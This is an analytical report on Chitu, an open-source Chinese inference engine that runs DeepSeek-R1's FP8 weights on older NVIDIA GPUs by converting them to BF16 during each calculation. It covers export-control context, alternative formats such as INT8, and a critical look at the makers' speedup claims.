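# Chitu: an inference engine for running FP8 models on older NVIDIA GPUs and Chinese chips

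## What Chitu is and the problem it was built to solve

Chitu (赤兔) is an open-source inference engine, which is software that loads a trained large language model, schedules users' requests and runs the calculations that produce the answers. It is named after Red Hare, a horse in Chinese history famous for its speed. Zhai Jidong's group at Tsinghua University's Institute of High Performance Computing released it on 14 March 2025 with Qingcheng.AI (清程极智), a Beijing startup that came out of the same institute. The group put the code on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use it, change it and build it into a commercial product. This report cites the README of that first release as thu-pacman's *Chitu* (2025), after the group's account name.

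In a launch announcement carried by the Chinese chip-industry site Laoyaoba, Chitu's makers presented it as the first engine to run FP8 models "natively" on GPUs outside NVIDIA's Hopper generation and on a range of Chinese chips. FP8 is an 8-bit number format that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to store most of the weights (the learned numbers) of its V3 and R1 models. NVIDIA's Hopper accelerators, a 2022 generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, can calculate in FP8 directly. The makers also said Chitu ran 3.15 times as fast as some foreign open-source frameworks while using half as many GPUs.

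The word "natively" is an overstatement. Software cannot add FP8 arithmetic circuits to a chip that lacks them, and the release notes in PyPI's *Chitu* (2025), the project's entry in the main index of Python packages, describe the first version as converting FP8 weights to a 16-bit format while the model ran. The weights stayed in FP8 in memory, but the arithmetic was 16-bit. TMTPOST's *Tsinghua-Backed Startup Qingcheng Jizhi Open-Sources Large Model Inference Engine "Chitu"* (2025) also reported that the first release targeted existing NVIDIA GPUs, with versions for Chinese chips to follow.

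### Why memory matters so much in inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a request arrives, the engine first reads the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for hundreds or thousands of tokens. The chip's multiplication speed therefore usually limits how fast prefill runs.

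In the next stage, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights from memory again at every step. An A800, the Chinese-market version of NVIDIA's 2020 A100, can do about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The 40 GB version reads about 1.6 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it can do roughly 200 operations for every byte it reads. Decoding for a single user needs only about one, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

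An engine can improve on this by processing several requests together, so that the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them. The number of requests processed together is the batch size. With a large enough batch, arithmetic becomes the limit again. DeepSeek-R1 needs a larger batch than most models to reach that point because it is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and different requests use different parts of the model. A larger batch therefore increases the number of weights to fetch as well as the number of requests that share each one.

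Chitu's design depends on thu-pacman's argument that decoding "mainly depends on memory bandwidth", so half as many GPUs reading half as much data should take no longer. The argument is sound for small batches, as long as the conversion takes little time. It gets weaker as the batch grows, and it does not apply to prefill, where halving the number of GPUs halves the compute available for long prompts.

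### The number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that picks a power of two, and a mantissa that picks a step between that power and the next. DeepSeek uses a variant of FP8 with the name E4M3, for its four exponent bits and three mantissa bits; the eighth bit is the sign. Apart from the very smallest values, the number that the bits stand for is

(−1)^s × 2^(e−7) × (1 + m/8)

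where s is the sign bit, e the exponent field and m the mantissa field. Between 1 and 2 this allows eight values: 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on up to 1.875. Between 2 and 4 there are again eight, now a quarter apart. The largest value is 448. Such a narrow range would not do for raw weights, so DeepSeek divides them into blocks of 128 by 128 and stores one extra number with each block, the block scale, by which the engine multiplies the stored values to recover their true size.

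BF16, the 16-bit format that most recent AI chips support, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It covers a much wider range than the FP8 format E4M3 and has 128 steps between consecutive powers of two, where E4M3 has eight. FP4 has only four bits in total. INT8 is also an 8-bit format, but it holds evenly spaced whole numbers from −128 to 127, whereas FP8 values are closer together near zero.

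| Format | Layout | Bytes per weight | Memory for 671 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 mantissa bits | 2 | 1,342 GB |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 sign, 4 exponent, 3 mantissa bits | 1 | 671 GB |
| INT8 | 8-bit integer | 1 | 671 GB |
| FP4 | usually 1 sign, 2 exponent, 1 mantissa bit | 0.5 | 336 GB |

The last column is simple multiplication and leaves out the block scales, the parts of the model that DeepSeek keeps at higher precision, and the working memory for each conversation.

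### The squeeze of early 2025

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, and Chinese companies wanted to run the model on their own machines. Qingcheng.AI received a large batch of orders for such private deployments, according to Tian (田, 2026) in *自带“冠军基因”的团队想让国产芯片“跑起来”*, a profile of the company in the newspaper *China Science Daily*. The weights were in FP8, but most Chinese chips could not calculate in that format, and neither could NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, such as the A100 and A800.

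According to Tang Shizhi, a co-founder of Qingcheng.AI who speaks for Chitu in the profile, firms usually had to convert the weights either to BF16, which doubled the memory needed, or to INT8, which reduced accuracy. A server with eight 40 GB A800s has 320 GB of GPU memory, so R1 needs at least five such servers in BF16 and three in FP8. In its own tests, thu-pacman used six and three. A company with only three or four of these servers could therefore run R1 in FP8 but not in BF16.

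The accuracy lost by converting a model to INT8 is harder to estimate. Many older chips, including the A800, can calculate in INT8, and the weights take up no more memory than in FP8. But INT8 values are evenly spaced, while FP8 values are closer together near zero, so the conversion rounds smaller weights more coarsely. How much this hurts accuracy depends on the model and how carefully it is converted. Tang, who had a competing product to sell, assumed there would be a loss, but a buyer would do better to measure it.

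Chitu keeps the weights in memory as FP8 and converts them only when it uses them, which preserves the smaller memory footprint without going through INT8.

### Which chips China could buy, 2022 to 2026

US export controls were a major reason Chinese firms were working with older hardware. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the rules to cover those too. So most of the A800s that Chinese firms had bought legally were well over a year old when Chitu appeared.

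NVIDIA then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. It is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but it is a Hopper chip and supports FP8. The Korea Times' *Chinese startup challenges Nvidia's AI lead with new chip framework* correctly noted in March 2025 that Washington had barred the H100 and H800 from sale to China, but the H20 was still legal. FP8 hardware was therefore scarce but still available, and the case for Chitu rested on the machines that firms already had and on Chinese chips. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

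On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a far more powerful Hopper chip. BIS put this into effect on 13 January 2026 by moving the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). But in mid-July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

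By then, exports to China needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licenses that the Chinese government granted case by case, and that most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The gap between approved and delivered chips grew large. License records that a US House committee released on 19 November covered 879,868 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies, but it was unclear how many had arrived, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved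 AI chips to China* (2026).

According to the same story, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. So at the start of December 2026 a Chinese firm could in principle obtain an H200 under a US license, but NVIDIA had no current plans to ship one. Newer and faster chips remained under a US ban.

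Renting chips abroad has also become harder. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers, anywhere in the world, that provide computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China. Data centers already doing so must obtain a license within 90 days to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Analysts in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expect the incoming Democratic-led Congress to tighten the controls. None of this affects the A800s already in Chinese server rooms, which Chitu's first release was for.

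### Qingcheng.AI

Young researchers from Zhai's institute founded Qingcheng.AI in December 2023, with Zhai as chief scientist. The chief executive, Tang Xiongchao, studied at Tsinghua and, after a doctorate, worked at the software company Sangfor and at ByteDance. Tang Shizhi was a leading member of Tsinghua's student supercomputing team, which Zhai has coached since 2014. The team has won more than ten world titles under Zhai, always on NVIDIA GPUs. According to Tian, one motive for the company was to do the same with Chinese hardware.

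In 2021 the group began work on Bagualu (八卦炉), a system for training very large models on a Chinese supercomputer, using more than 100,000 Chinese-made servers. Few teams probably had comparable experience of making AI software run well at that scale without NVIDIA hardware. But training a model on a supercomputer differs from answering many users' requests on a handful of servers, so success at the first is only moderate evidence that the group could do the second.

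The company also describes Chitu as more home-grown than it is. Tang Shizhi told Tian that the team had written all of it, "from the very first line of code", and that the result was fully under the team's control. But in the launch README, thu-pacman thanked DeepSeek and two widely used open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, and acknowledged adapting some functions from them. Such borrowing is normal in open-source software, but it means that "fully independent" is not literally true, which matters to buyers who choose Chitu for its independence from foreign code.

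The company came out of Tsinghua, which also took a stake in it through a technology transfer in February 2026. China Telecom and Hanhui Capital (瀚晖资本) jointly led its Series A round, which was completed in October and included the AI company SenseTime. Both the stake and the round are reported in *模速WOW时刻｜清程极智完成A轮融资，持续深耕国产算力软硬协同* (2026), a promotional article by the Shanghai AI incubator Mosu Space (模速空间). thu-pacman had already thanked China Telecom as a partner on launch day, along with Huawei and the Chinese chipmakers MetaX and Enflame, and the team thanks it again in *Chitu「赤兔」* (2026), a later version of the README. Praise for Chitu from China Telecom or these chipmakers is therefore not disinterested.

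Chitu now comes in a free, open-source edition and a commercial one, according to Mosu Space, and since the launch the company has also sold servers with the engine preinstalled. In *Chitu「赤兔」* the team warns that it cannot guarantee timely fixes for every problem in the free edition, and it gives an email address for users who need professional help. A firm that uses this edition in production should therefore have engineers who can maintain it.

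## Running an FP8 model on a chip without FP8 arithmetic

A company that wants to run DeepSeek-R1 on A800s can convert the weights to BF16 in advance, requantize them to INT8 (round them again, to whole numbers), or leave them in FP8 and have the engine convert them during each calculation, as Chitu does. The best method depends mainly on how much GPU memory the company has and how much of its work is reading long prompts.

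### What is in DeepSeek's files

DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, largely with FP8 arithmetic, according to its December 2024 technical report. It published the weights only in FP8. Because no more precise version is public, a conversion is accurate if it stays close to the FP8 weights.

For each stored FP8 value q, the real weight is

w = s × q

where s is the scale of the 128 by 128 block that the weight belongs to. The blocks are small in order to contain the effect of unusually large weights. A very large weight forces a large scale on its block, which pushes the other weights in the block toward the bottom of FP8's range, where they lose precision. With one scale per block, this affects 16,384 weights and not a whole matrix of millions. The scales take up little space: at four bytes each, they add about 0.16 GB to R1's 671 GB.

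DeepSeek also published code for the multiplication. A copy on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, converts each FP8 weight to a 32-bit format, multiplies it by its block scale and stores the result in the user's chosen format.

### Converting the whole model to BF16

The simplest method is to do this multiplication once for every weight and save the results. DeepSeek wrote a script for this, also on Hugging Face, that reads the model's files one at a time and writes a new set in BF16. Any engine that runs BF16 models can then run R1 without special kernels or converting weights during inference. FlagOS, an open-source software project for many kinds of AI chips, offered R1 in this form for GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

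The conversion script can be hard to run on the machines that need it. A user named duanyu reported this problem in *fp8转bf16的脚本在A100上无法执行* ("the FP8-to-BF16 script won't run on an A100"). The script probably failed because DeepSeek wrote it in Triton, a language for GPU programs, and Triton's compiler did not accept E4M3 numbers on Ampere chips such as the A100. People who tried to run an FP8 model from Alibaba's Qwen team on an A100 got an error message to that effect. But this is a minor obstacle, because a company can convert the model on another machine or download a BF16 copy someone else has made.

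The main problem with BF16 is memory, because the weights take up twice as much as in FP8. In FP8 they fit on three servers with eight 40 GB A800s each (960 GB in all). Spread evenly, they take up 28 GB on each of the 24 GPUs, which leaves 12 GB per GPU for the engine's working memory, mostly the stored record of each conversation. In BF16 the weights just fit on five servers, with about 6 GB left per GPU. Six servers leave 12 GB per GPU again, which may be why thu-pacman used six for its BF16 tests.

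### Requantizing to INT8

An A100 can do 624 trillion INT8 operations a second, twice its BF16 rate, according to slides from a Tsinghua University course on large-model computing. INT8 is therefore the only one of these methods that both reduces the memory needed and speeds up the arithmetic.

To use the INT8 circuits, however, the engine also has to round the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model calculates from a user's text. Someone also has to produce the new weights and check that the model still works. The Chinese delivery company Meituan did this for R1, as it described in an article reposted as BestHub's *INT8 Quantization and Inference Optimization of DeepSeek R1 Model*. It converted the FP8 weights to BF16 and then to INT8, in two versions:

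- **Block-wise:** each 128 by 128 block has its own scale. Meituan's code, on Hugging Face, finds the largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign, and divides it by 127 to get the scale. The engine then has to apply many scales in the course of one matrix multiplication.
- **Channel-wise:** a whole channel (a row or column of the weight matrix) shares one scale. This means less work for the engine, but one unusually large weight affects the precision of the entire channel.

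In Meituan's tests on 80 GB A100s, the block-wise INT8 version produced 33% more output than BF16, and the channel-wise INT8 version produced up to 50% more. Each test used 32 GPUs, but the INT8 model was small enough to run as two copies on 16 GPUs each. The gain therefore came from using less memory as well as from faster arithmetic.

The block-wise INT8 version scored 95.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 95.5 for BF16, and both scored 87.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Tang Shizhi of Qingcheng.AI assumed that INT8 reduces accuracy, and these results are evidence against that, but they are not conclusive. R1 gets nearly all of GSM8K right in any format, so the test is unlikely to reveal small losses, and neither test needs the very long chains of reasoning that people use R1 for.

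The number formats help explain why the loss was small. Suppose the largest weight in a block becomes 448 in FP8 and 127 in INT8. INT8 then has finer steps for weights larger than about one-fourteenth of the largest, and FP8 has finer steps for smaller ones. Requantizing therefore loses precision mainly in the small weights, which usually contribute less to the result.

INT8 is also an established method on Chinese hardware. vLLM's *DeepSeek-R1*, a deployment guide for Huawei's Ascend chips, uses a version of R1 with both weights and activations in INT8. This version needs either one server with sixteen 64 GB chips or two older servers with eight each.

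### How Chitu converts the weights

In Chitu's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the developers compare their method to W8A16, which stands for 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Engineers also call it weight-only FP8. For each matrix multiplication, the kernel goes through these steps:

1. It reads a group of FP8 weights, at one byte each, and their block scales from the GPU's main memory.
2. It converts the weights to BF16 in the small, fast memory on the chip itself.
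3. It multiplies them by the BF16 activations, using the chip's ordinary 16-bit circuits.
4. It discards the BF16 weights and moves on to the next group.

Chitu converts and multiplies the weights in one kernel, so the chip reads only one byte per weight from main memory. If a separate program converted the weights first, the chip would have to read one byte per weight, write two bytes back to main memory and then read those two for the multiplication, for a total of five bytes. A model already in BF16 requires reading only two bytes per weight.

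In the first release, users turned the method on with `infer.soft_fp8=True`, as in thu-pacman's launch command for R1. Later versions have a more general setting, `raise_lower_bit_float_to`, which takes the name of the target format. On 28 March 2025, two weeks after the launch, thu-pacman added conversion from FP8 to FP16, an older 16-bit format, "to support more GPUs". NVIDIA GPUs older than Ampere can calculate quickly in FP16 but not in BF16.

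Version 0.3.0, released on 29 April 2025, added conversion from FP4 to FP8 or BF16, according to thu-pacman. Storing the weights in FP4 halves memory use again, but DeepSeek's FP8 weights first have to be rounded to FP4, which does lose information.

### One weight, bit by bit

The arithmetic in step 2 has to take very little compute, because the chip repeats it for billions of weights. According to Chitu's FAQ, converting floating-point numbers is more complex than converting integers. The FAQ refers readers to an article on the Chinese site Zhihu for the details. The following example shows how the conversion can work, using the method in vLLM's code. Chitu's kernels may arrange the steps differently.

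In E4M3 the number 1.5 is 0 0111 100. The exponent field is 7, so the power of two is 2^(7−7) = 1, and the mantissa 100 stands for one half. To get to BF16, the kernel copies these bits into the larger fields and fills the gaps with zeros:

| Stage | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored in E4M3 | 0 | 0111 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Same bits in BF16's fields | 0 | 00000111 | 1000000 | 1.5 × 2^−120 |
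| After multiplying by 2^120 | 0 | 01111111 | 1000000 | 1.5 |

The middle value is tiny because BF16 subtracts 127 from the exponent field, while E4M3 subtracts 7. The difference is always 120, so multiplying by 2^120 corrects every weight. FP16 subtracts 15, so its correction is 2^8.

Moving the bits takes a few simple integer operations, and the chip never has to process the byte as an FP8 number, which avoids the problem with the Triton compiler. Multiplying by 2^120 adds no work to the kernel, because the kernel already has to multiply by the block scale. vLLM's code multiplies each scale by 2^120 once, when it loads the model.

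The method also works for the smallest E4M3 values, which have an exponent field of zero and follow a slightly different rule. BF16 has the same rule for its own smallest values, so the correction is the same. However, the chip must not round these tiny intermediate numbers to zero, as some chips do to save time.

### What "lossless" and "native" mean

In its launch report, TMTPOST described Chitu as making "lossless" deployment of R1 possible. The conversion from E4M3 to BF16 is indeed lossless. It never has to round, because an E4M3 number has at most four significant binary digits, BF16 has room for eight, and every finite E4M3 value lies well within BF16's range.

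Multiplying a weight by its block scale can introduce rounding error. The scale is a 32-bit number with up to 24 significant binary digits, and the product usually needs more than the eight that BF16 has. For example, a weight of 1.125 times a scale of 1.0078125 is 1.1337890625, but the nearest BF16 number is 1.1328125, which is about 0.09% lower. This rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.4%, except for numbers far too small to matter, while DeepSeek's own rounding to FP8 could change one by up to about 6%.

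DeepSeek's BF16 script rounds in the same place, when it stores the product. In vLLM's code the rounding starts earlier, because the code converts the scale itself to the model's 16-bit format. A kernel can also avoid rounding the weights altogether. All the weights in a block share a scale, so it can multiply the unscaled weights by the activations, add up the results in 32-bit precision and apply the scale to the total:

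s·q₁·x₁ + s·q₂·x₂ + … = s × (q₁·x₁ + q₂·x₂ + …)

where the x values are activations. This is more exact but takes more work, since the kernel has to keep a separate total for each block.

R1's answers on an A800 would not be identical to those on an H20 even if the conversion were perfect. An engine that uses a Hopper chip's FP8 circuits must also round the activations to FP8, whereas Chitu keeps them in 16 bits, so Chitu's arithmetic is, if anything, more precise. "Lossless" reasonably describes how Chitu converts the weights, apart from the small error in scaling. "Native" is true only of the files, which Chitu loads in FP8 as DeepSeek published them, without a separate conversion beforehand.

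A method that is accurate in theory can still be implemented incorrectly. While adding weight-only FP8 for mixture-of-experts models to SGLang, the developer ehuaa (2025, *enable moe marlin fp8 for Ampere GPU*) found that a Qwen model was as accurate as in BF16 but that DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by about 10%. Rounding errors of a fraction of a percent are unlikely to cause that, so a mistake in the code is the more probable explanation. This result is not evidence about Chitu's kernels, but a company should run its own accuracy test on any engine that uses this method, including Chitu.

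### What the method costs

In decoding with few users, the conversion adds almost no time, because the chip can convert one group of weights while it waits for the next to arrive from memory. Prefill and large batches leave no such idle time. A kernel handles a long prompt in chunks of tokens and usually converts the same weights again for each chunk, so the extra work grows with the prompt's length.

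vLLM's developers considered this serious enough to build in a warning. When vLLM uses weight-only FP8 on a GPU without FP8 arithmetic, it displays a message that the method "may degrade performance for compute-heavy workloads".

Weight-only FP8 also gives up the speed of 8-bit arithmetic. According to the Tsinghua slides, an H100 does twice as many FP8 operations a second as BF16 operations. An A800 running an FP8 model in Chitu gets no such gain because it does all its multiplications in BF16, but 24 A800s running an INT8 model have the same peak arithmetic speed as 48 running BF16.

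| | BF16 copy | INT8 version | Weight-only FP8 (Chitu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for R1's weights | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 671 GB |
| Fewest servers with eight 40 GB A800s | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Peak arithmetic per A800, in trillions of operations a second | 312 | 624 | 312 |
| Change to DeepSeek's weights | Small rounding error from the scales | Second rounding, mostly of small weights | Small rounding error from the scales, or none |
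| Work before first use | Convert the files once | Requantize and test accuracy | None |
| Extra work during use | None | Round activations, apply scales | Convert weights, apply scales |

BF16 is therefore the better choice for a company with plenty of GPU memory and long prompts. If memory is short and prompts are long or users are many, INT8 is worth testing first, as long as a well-tested INT8 version of the model exists. Weight-only FP8 makes most sense for a company that is short of memory, has few simultaneous users and wants to run models as soon as they are published. Chitu's makers write in their FAQ that the method typically improves performance for the money, and improves raw speed only in exceptional cases.

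### Was Chitu first?

In the announcement on Laoyaoba, Chitu's makers claimed to be first outside the Hopper generation, which is wrong if taken literally. NVIDIA's Ada generation, which includes the RTX 4090, also has FP8 arithmetic, and vLLM's *FP8*, a documentation page from 2024, already listed it among the GPUs with full FP8 support.

The announcement also mentioned GPUs older than Hopper, but vLLM had run FP8 models on those earlier too. Goin, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *vLLM brings FP8 inference to the open source community*, dated vLLM's FP8 support to version 0.5, in mid-2024. According to the same documentation page, Ampere GPUs could run weight-only FP8 through Marlin, a set of kernels that multiply low-precision weights by 16-bit activations. By August 2024, vLLM's developers had announced that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could run in FP8 on eight A100s. Weight-only FP8 was therefore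 available on Ampere at least seven months before Chitu appeared.

DeepSeek's models were harder to support. Unlike Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, they are mixtures of experts, and vLLM ran those with a different kernel that could not do the conversion. In halexan (2024), in *[Feature]: DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct-FP8 on 8xA100*, a user asked about running an FP8 version of an earlier DeepSeek model on A100s, and a vLLM developer replied that there was no workaround and that support would take time.

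The block scales were also an obstacle because Marlin supported only one scale per channel or one per group of weights within a channel, not one per square block. According to the discussion on Qwen's model page, users were still running into these limits in late April 2025, when they tried to run a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with block scales on A100s and RTX 3090s.

vLLM's developers merged a change that solved both problems on 5 May 2025, about seven weeks after Chitu's release, and shipped it in version 0.9.0. Their solution for the scales was simple. The code in vLLM copies each block scale 128 times, so that a square block becomes 128 groups of the kind Marlin already understood. For R1 the copies take up around 10 GB, which is a small price on servers with 960 GB.

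SGLang took longer to add support. In August 2025, a developer proposed block-scaled FP8 on Ampere (qeternity, 2025). Later that month, ehuaa proposed the version for mixture-of-experts models, with a kernel taken from vLLM. That second change was still waiting for approval at the end of December.

Chitu was ahead of both vLLM and SGLang in running DeepSeek-R1's original FP8 files on Ampere GPUs. That was useful in March 2025, but much narrower than what its makers announced. No public code supported the part of their claim about Chinese chips at the time, because the first release was for NVIDIA GPUs.

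The lead over vLLM was also short, and weight-only conversion has since become routine there. By February 2026, vLLM's Marlin kernels could handle FP8 and MXFP4, a newer 4-bit format. In mgoin (2026), in *[Kernel] Add MXFP8 to Marlin GEMM/MoE and refactor Mxfp8LinearOp*, a vLLM developer proposed adding MXFP8, an 8-bit relative of MXFP4, mostly by combining parts the kernels already had.

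## Checking the claimed speedups

In the announcement on Laoyaoba, Chitu's makers claimed that it ran 3.15 times as fast with half the GPUs in tests on a cluster of A800s, but they did not name the frameworks they had compared it with. The South China Morning Post, in a story that The Korea Times also carried, reported the figure as a "315 percent increase", which would literally mean 4.15 times the original speed.

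The measurements in thu-pacman's launch README fit the lower figure. However, nearly all of the speedup came from CUDA graphs, a standard feature that was enabled in Chitu but disabled in vLLM.

### DeepSeek-R1 on A800s

thu-pacman ran R1 on servers with 40 GB A800s, one request at a time, and compared Chitu with vLLM. The speeds are in output tokens per second:

| | vLLM 0.7.3, BF16, 6 servers | Chitu 0.1.0, BF16, 6 servers | Chitu 0.1.0, FP8, 3 servers |
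|---|---|---|---|
| With CUDA graphs | Out of memory | 29.8 | 22.7 |
| Without CUDA graphs | 6.85 | 8.5 | 7.0 |

Dividing 22.7 by 6.85 gives 3.3, slightly above the headline figure of 3.15. The headline figure may come from an earlier measurement, since thu-pacman said a demonstration video used an older build with slightly different speeds.

Chitu's 22.7 tokens a second was measured with CUDA graphs, and vLLM's 6.85 without them. With graphs off in both engines, Chitu produced 7.0 tokens a second to vLLM's 6.85, a ratio of 1.02. Three successive changes lead from the vLLM result to the headline result. Switching to Chitu, still in BF16 on six servers, multiplied the speed by 1.24, turning on graphs multiplied it by 3.5, and moving to FP8 on three servers multiplied it by 0.76. If graphs had helped vLLM as much as they helped Chitu, vLLM would have produced about 24 tokens a second on six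 servers, slightly more than Chitu did on three.

Chitu still matched vLLM's speed with 24 GPUs instead of 48, because FP8 weights take up half the memory. For a company with only three of these servers, that saving mattered more than the speedup. But the announcement made this reduction in the hardware R1 needs sound like a speed improvement.

### Why CUDA graphs matter so much for one user

Normally the CPU launches each GPU kernel separately, and each launch takes time. A CUDA graph records a sequence of kernels, which the engine can then replay with a single launch. *Foundry* (2026) explains that decoding benefits most because it consists of many short kernels. With one request, each kernel involves so little work that the GPU can finish it before the CPU has launched the next one.

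The benefit is often much smaller than in Chitu's tests. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), graphs made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1.26 times as fast on an H100 with one request. Each kernel took about 30 microseconds to launch and 10 to run. On an L4, a much slower GPU, the speedup was only 1.03 times because the kernels ran for longer, so launch time mattered less.

In Chitu's BF16 test, graphs cut the time per token from 118 milliseconds to 34. The larger gain is plausible for R1, which has 61 layers and, as a mixture of experts, needs extra kernels to choose the experts and combine their results. Dividing the model among dozens of GPUs also leaves each GPU with less work per kernel. vLLM was about as slow as Chitu without graphs, so the problem was not specific to Chitu's code.

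However, graphs take up memory. Each graph works only for the batch size it was recorded for, so engines record graphs for a range of sizes and pad smaller batches to fit, according to *CoRun* (2026). For example, a batch of 31 tokens can use a graph for 32. Storing these graphs may be part of the reason vLLM ran out of memory.

Turning graphs off is a common workaround on 40 GB cards. The benchmark suite *AgentPerfBench* (2026) also turned them off in vLLM on A100s and when memory was tight. So the missing vLLM result does not mean that thu-pacman rigged the test. But BF16 weights leave about 12 GB free on each of the 48 GPUs, and Chitu ran with graphs in that space. Lowering vLLM's maximum context length or number of simultaneous requests might have made room for them. thu-pacman did not publish its vLLM settings and wrote that it was still working on the problem.

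### How much speed FP8 costs

thu-pacman also compared FP8 on three servers with BF16 on six, using Chitu for both. This is a better test of the FP8 method because the engine is the same. The last column is the FP8 speed divided by the BF16 speed, then doubled because the FP8 run used half as many GPUs.

| Batch size | BF16, 6 servers (tokens/s) | FP8, 3 servers (tokens/s) | FP8 speed relative to BF16 | Output per GPU relative to BF16 |
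|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8 | 22.7 | 76% | 1.52× |
| 4 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 89% | 1.78× |
| 8 | 129.8 | 108.9 | 84% | 1.68× |
| 16 | 181.4 | 159.0 | 88% | 1.75× |
| 32 | 244.1 | 214.5 | 88% | 1.76× |

This is where thu-pacman's claim of 1.5 to 1.8 times the output "per unit computing power" comes from. The arithmetic is right, and the gain is large enough to matter to anyone short of GPUs. But each user gets a slower answer than in BF16. At batch size 32, the FP8 system produced about 6.7 tokens a second for each user.

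thu-pacman's explanation, that memory bandwidth limits decoding, is less convincing. If it were right, FP8 should come closest to BF16 at batch size 1, where arithmetic matters least, but that is where it did worst.

A rough calculation suggests that memory bandwidth was not the main limit at that batch size. R1 uses about 37 GB of FP8 weights for each token, and the eight A800s in one server can together read about 12.4 TB a second. Even if only one server worked at a time, reading the weights would take about 3 milliseconds, but Chitu took 44 milliseconds per token. Most of the remaining time probably went to communication between GPUs and the fixed overhead of many small operations.

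The FP8 run also took about 10 milliseconds longer per token than the BF16 run, although it read less data and needed coordination between fewer servers. In principle, the FP8 conversion should add almost no time when serving one user. Chitu's first kernels for the conversion may have been inefficient. If so, later versions could be faster.

The table also stops at 32 requests. The conversion and the smaller number of GPUs should hurt performance more in larger batches, but there are no A800 figures to show by how much.

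### The H20 test

The H20 can calculate in FP8, so both engines could run R1's original files on it. thu-pacman tested them on two servers with eight H20s each:

| Batch size | vLLM 0.7.2 (tokens/s) | Chitu 0.1.0 (tokens/s) | Difference for Chitu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.16 | 22.1 | 4% faster |
| 16 | 205.09 | 202.1 | 1% slower |
| 256 | 1,148.67 | 780.3 | 32% slower |

This is the fairest comparison of the two engines in the README because both ran the same model at the same precision on the same hardware. Chitu was not meaningfully faster with few users and was clearly slower with many. thu-pacman acknowledged the result at 256 and promised to improve performance on large batches in later versions.

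A company choosing between the two GPUs can also compare the two tests. At batch size 16, each H20 produced about 1.9 times as many tokens per second as each A800 running FP8 in Chitu.

These speeds are now out of date for both engines. *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025) reports an October 2025 test in which one server with eight H20s ran DeepSeek-V3.1, a later model of the same size, at 38 tokens a second with one request and 865 with 64. The second figure is more than Chitu had produced from two servers with 256 requests. The report does not name the engine, and prompt and answer lengths may have differed, so the test is not a comparison with Chitu, but it does show how far the March 2025 results were from what the hardware could do.

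### What has come out since

thu-pacman soon removed vLLM from the published results. In the README for version 0.1.2, which dates from around the end of March 2025, thu-pacman kept Chitu's own speeds but dropped the vLLM columns from both the A800 and H20 tables. It promised a "more comprehensive comparison" in a technical report.

That report does not seem to have appeared. thu-pacman mentions no such report in the README for version 0.5.1, from February 2026. The README directs readers to the team's own performance data and warns that results vary with hardware, software and workload. *A Survey of Large-Model Inference Engines on Domestic Computing Platforms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews engines for Chinese chips, used technical papers as evidence where it could, but for Chitu it cited the code repository.

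Users have posted their own results in *用户实测 Evaluation by Users*, a Chitu discussion page on GitHub with 46 replies, covering hardware from consumer graphics cards to Huawei's Ascend chips. Most of the models are far smaller than R1. One user ran the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on an RTX 5090 and got 99 tokens a second with one request and 2,058 with 32. At 64 requests the total barely rose, to 2,069, while the average wait for the first token grew from 0.9 to 1.5 seconds.

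Other users ran into errors. Chitu failed on V100s, which are too old to calculate in BF16, and it crashed at batch size 32 on an accelerator from the Chinese company Hygon. Taken together, the user reports are useful evidence that people outside the team can run Chitu on many kinds of chips. They do little to show whether it is faster than the alternatives, because the users generally measured Chitu alone, and nobody appears to have repeated the R1 test on A800s.

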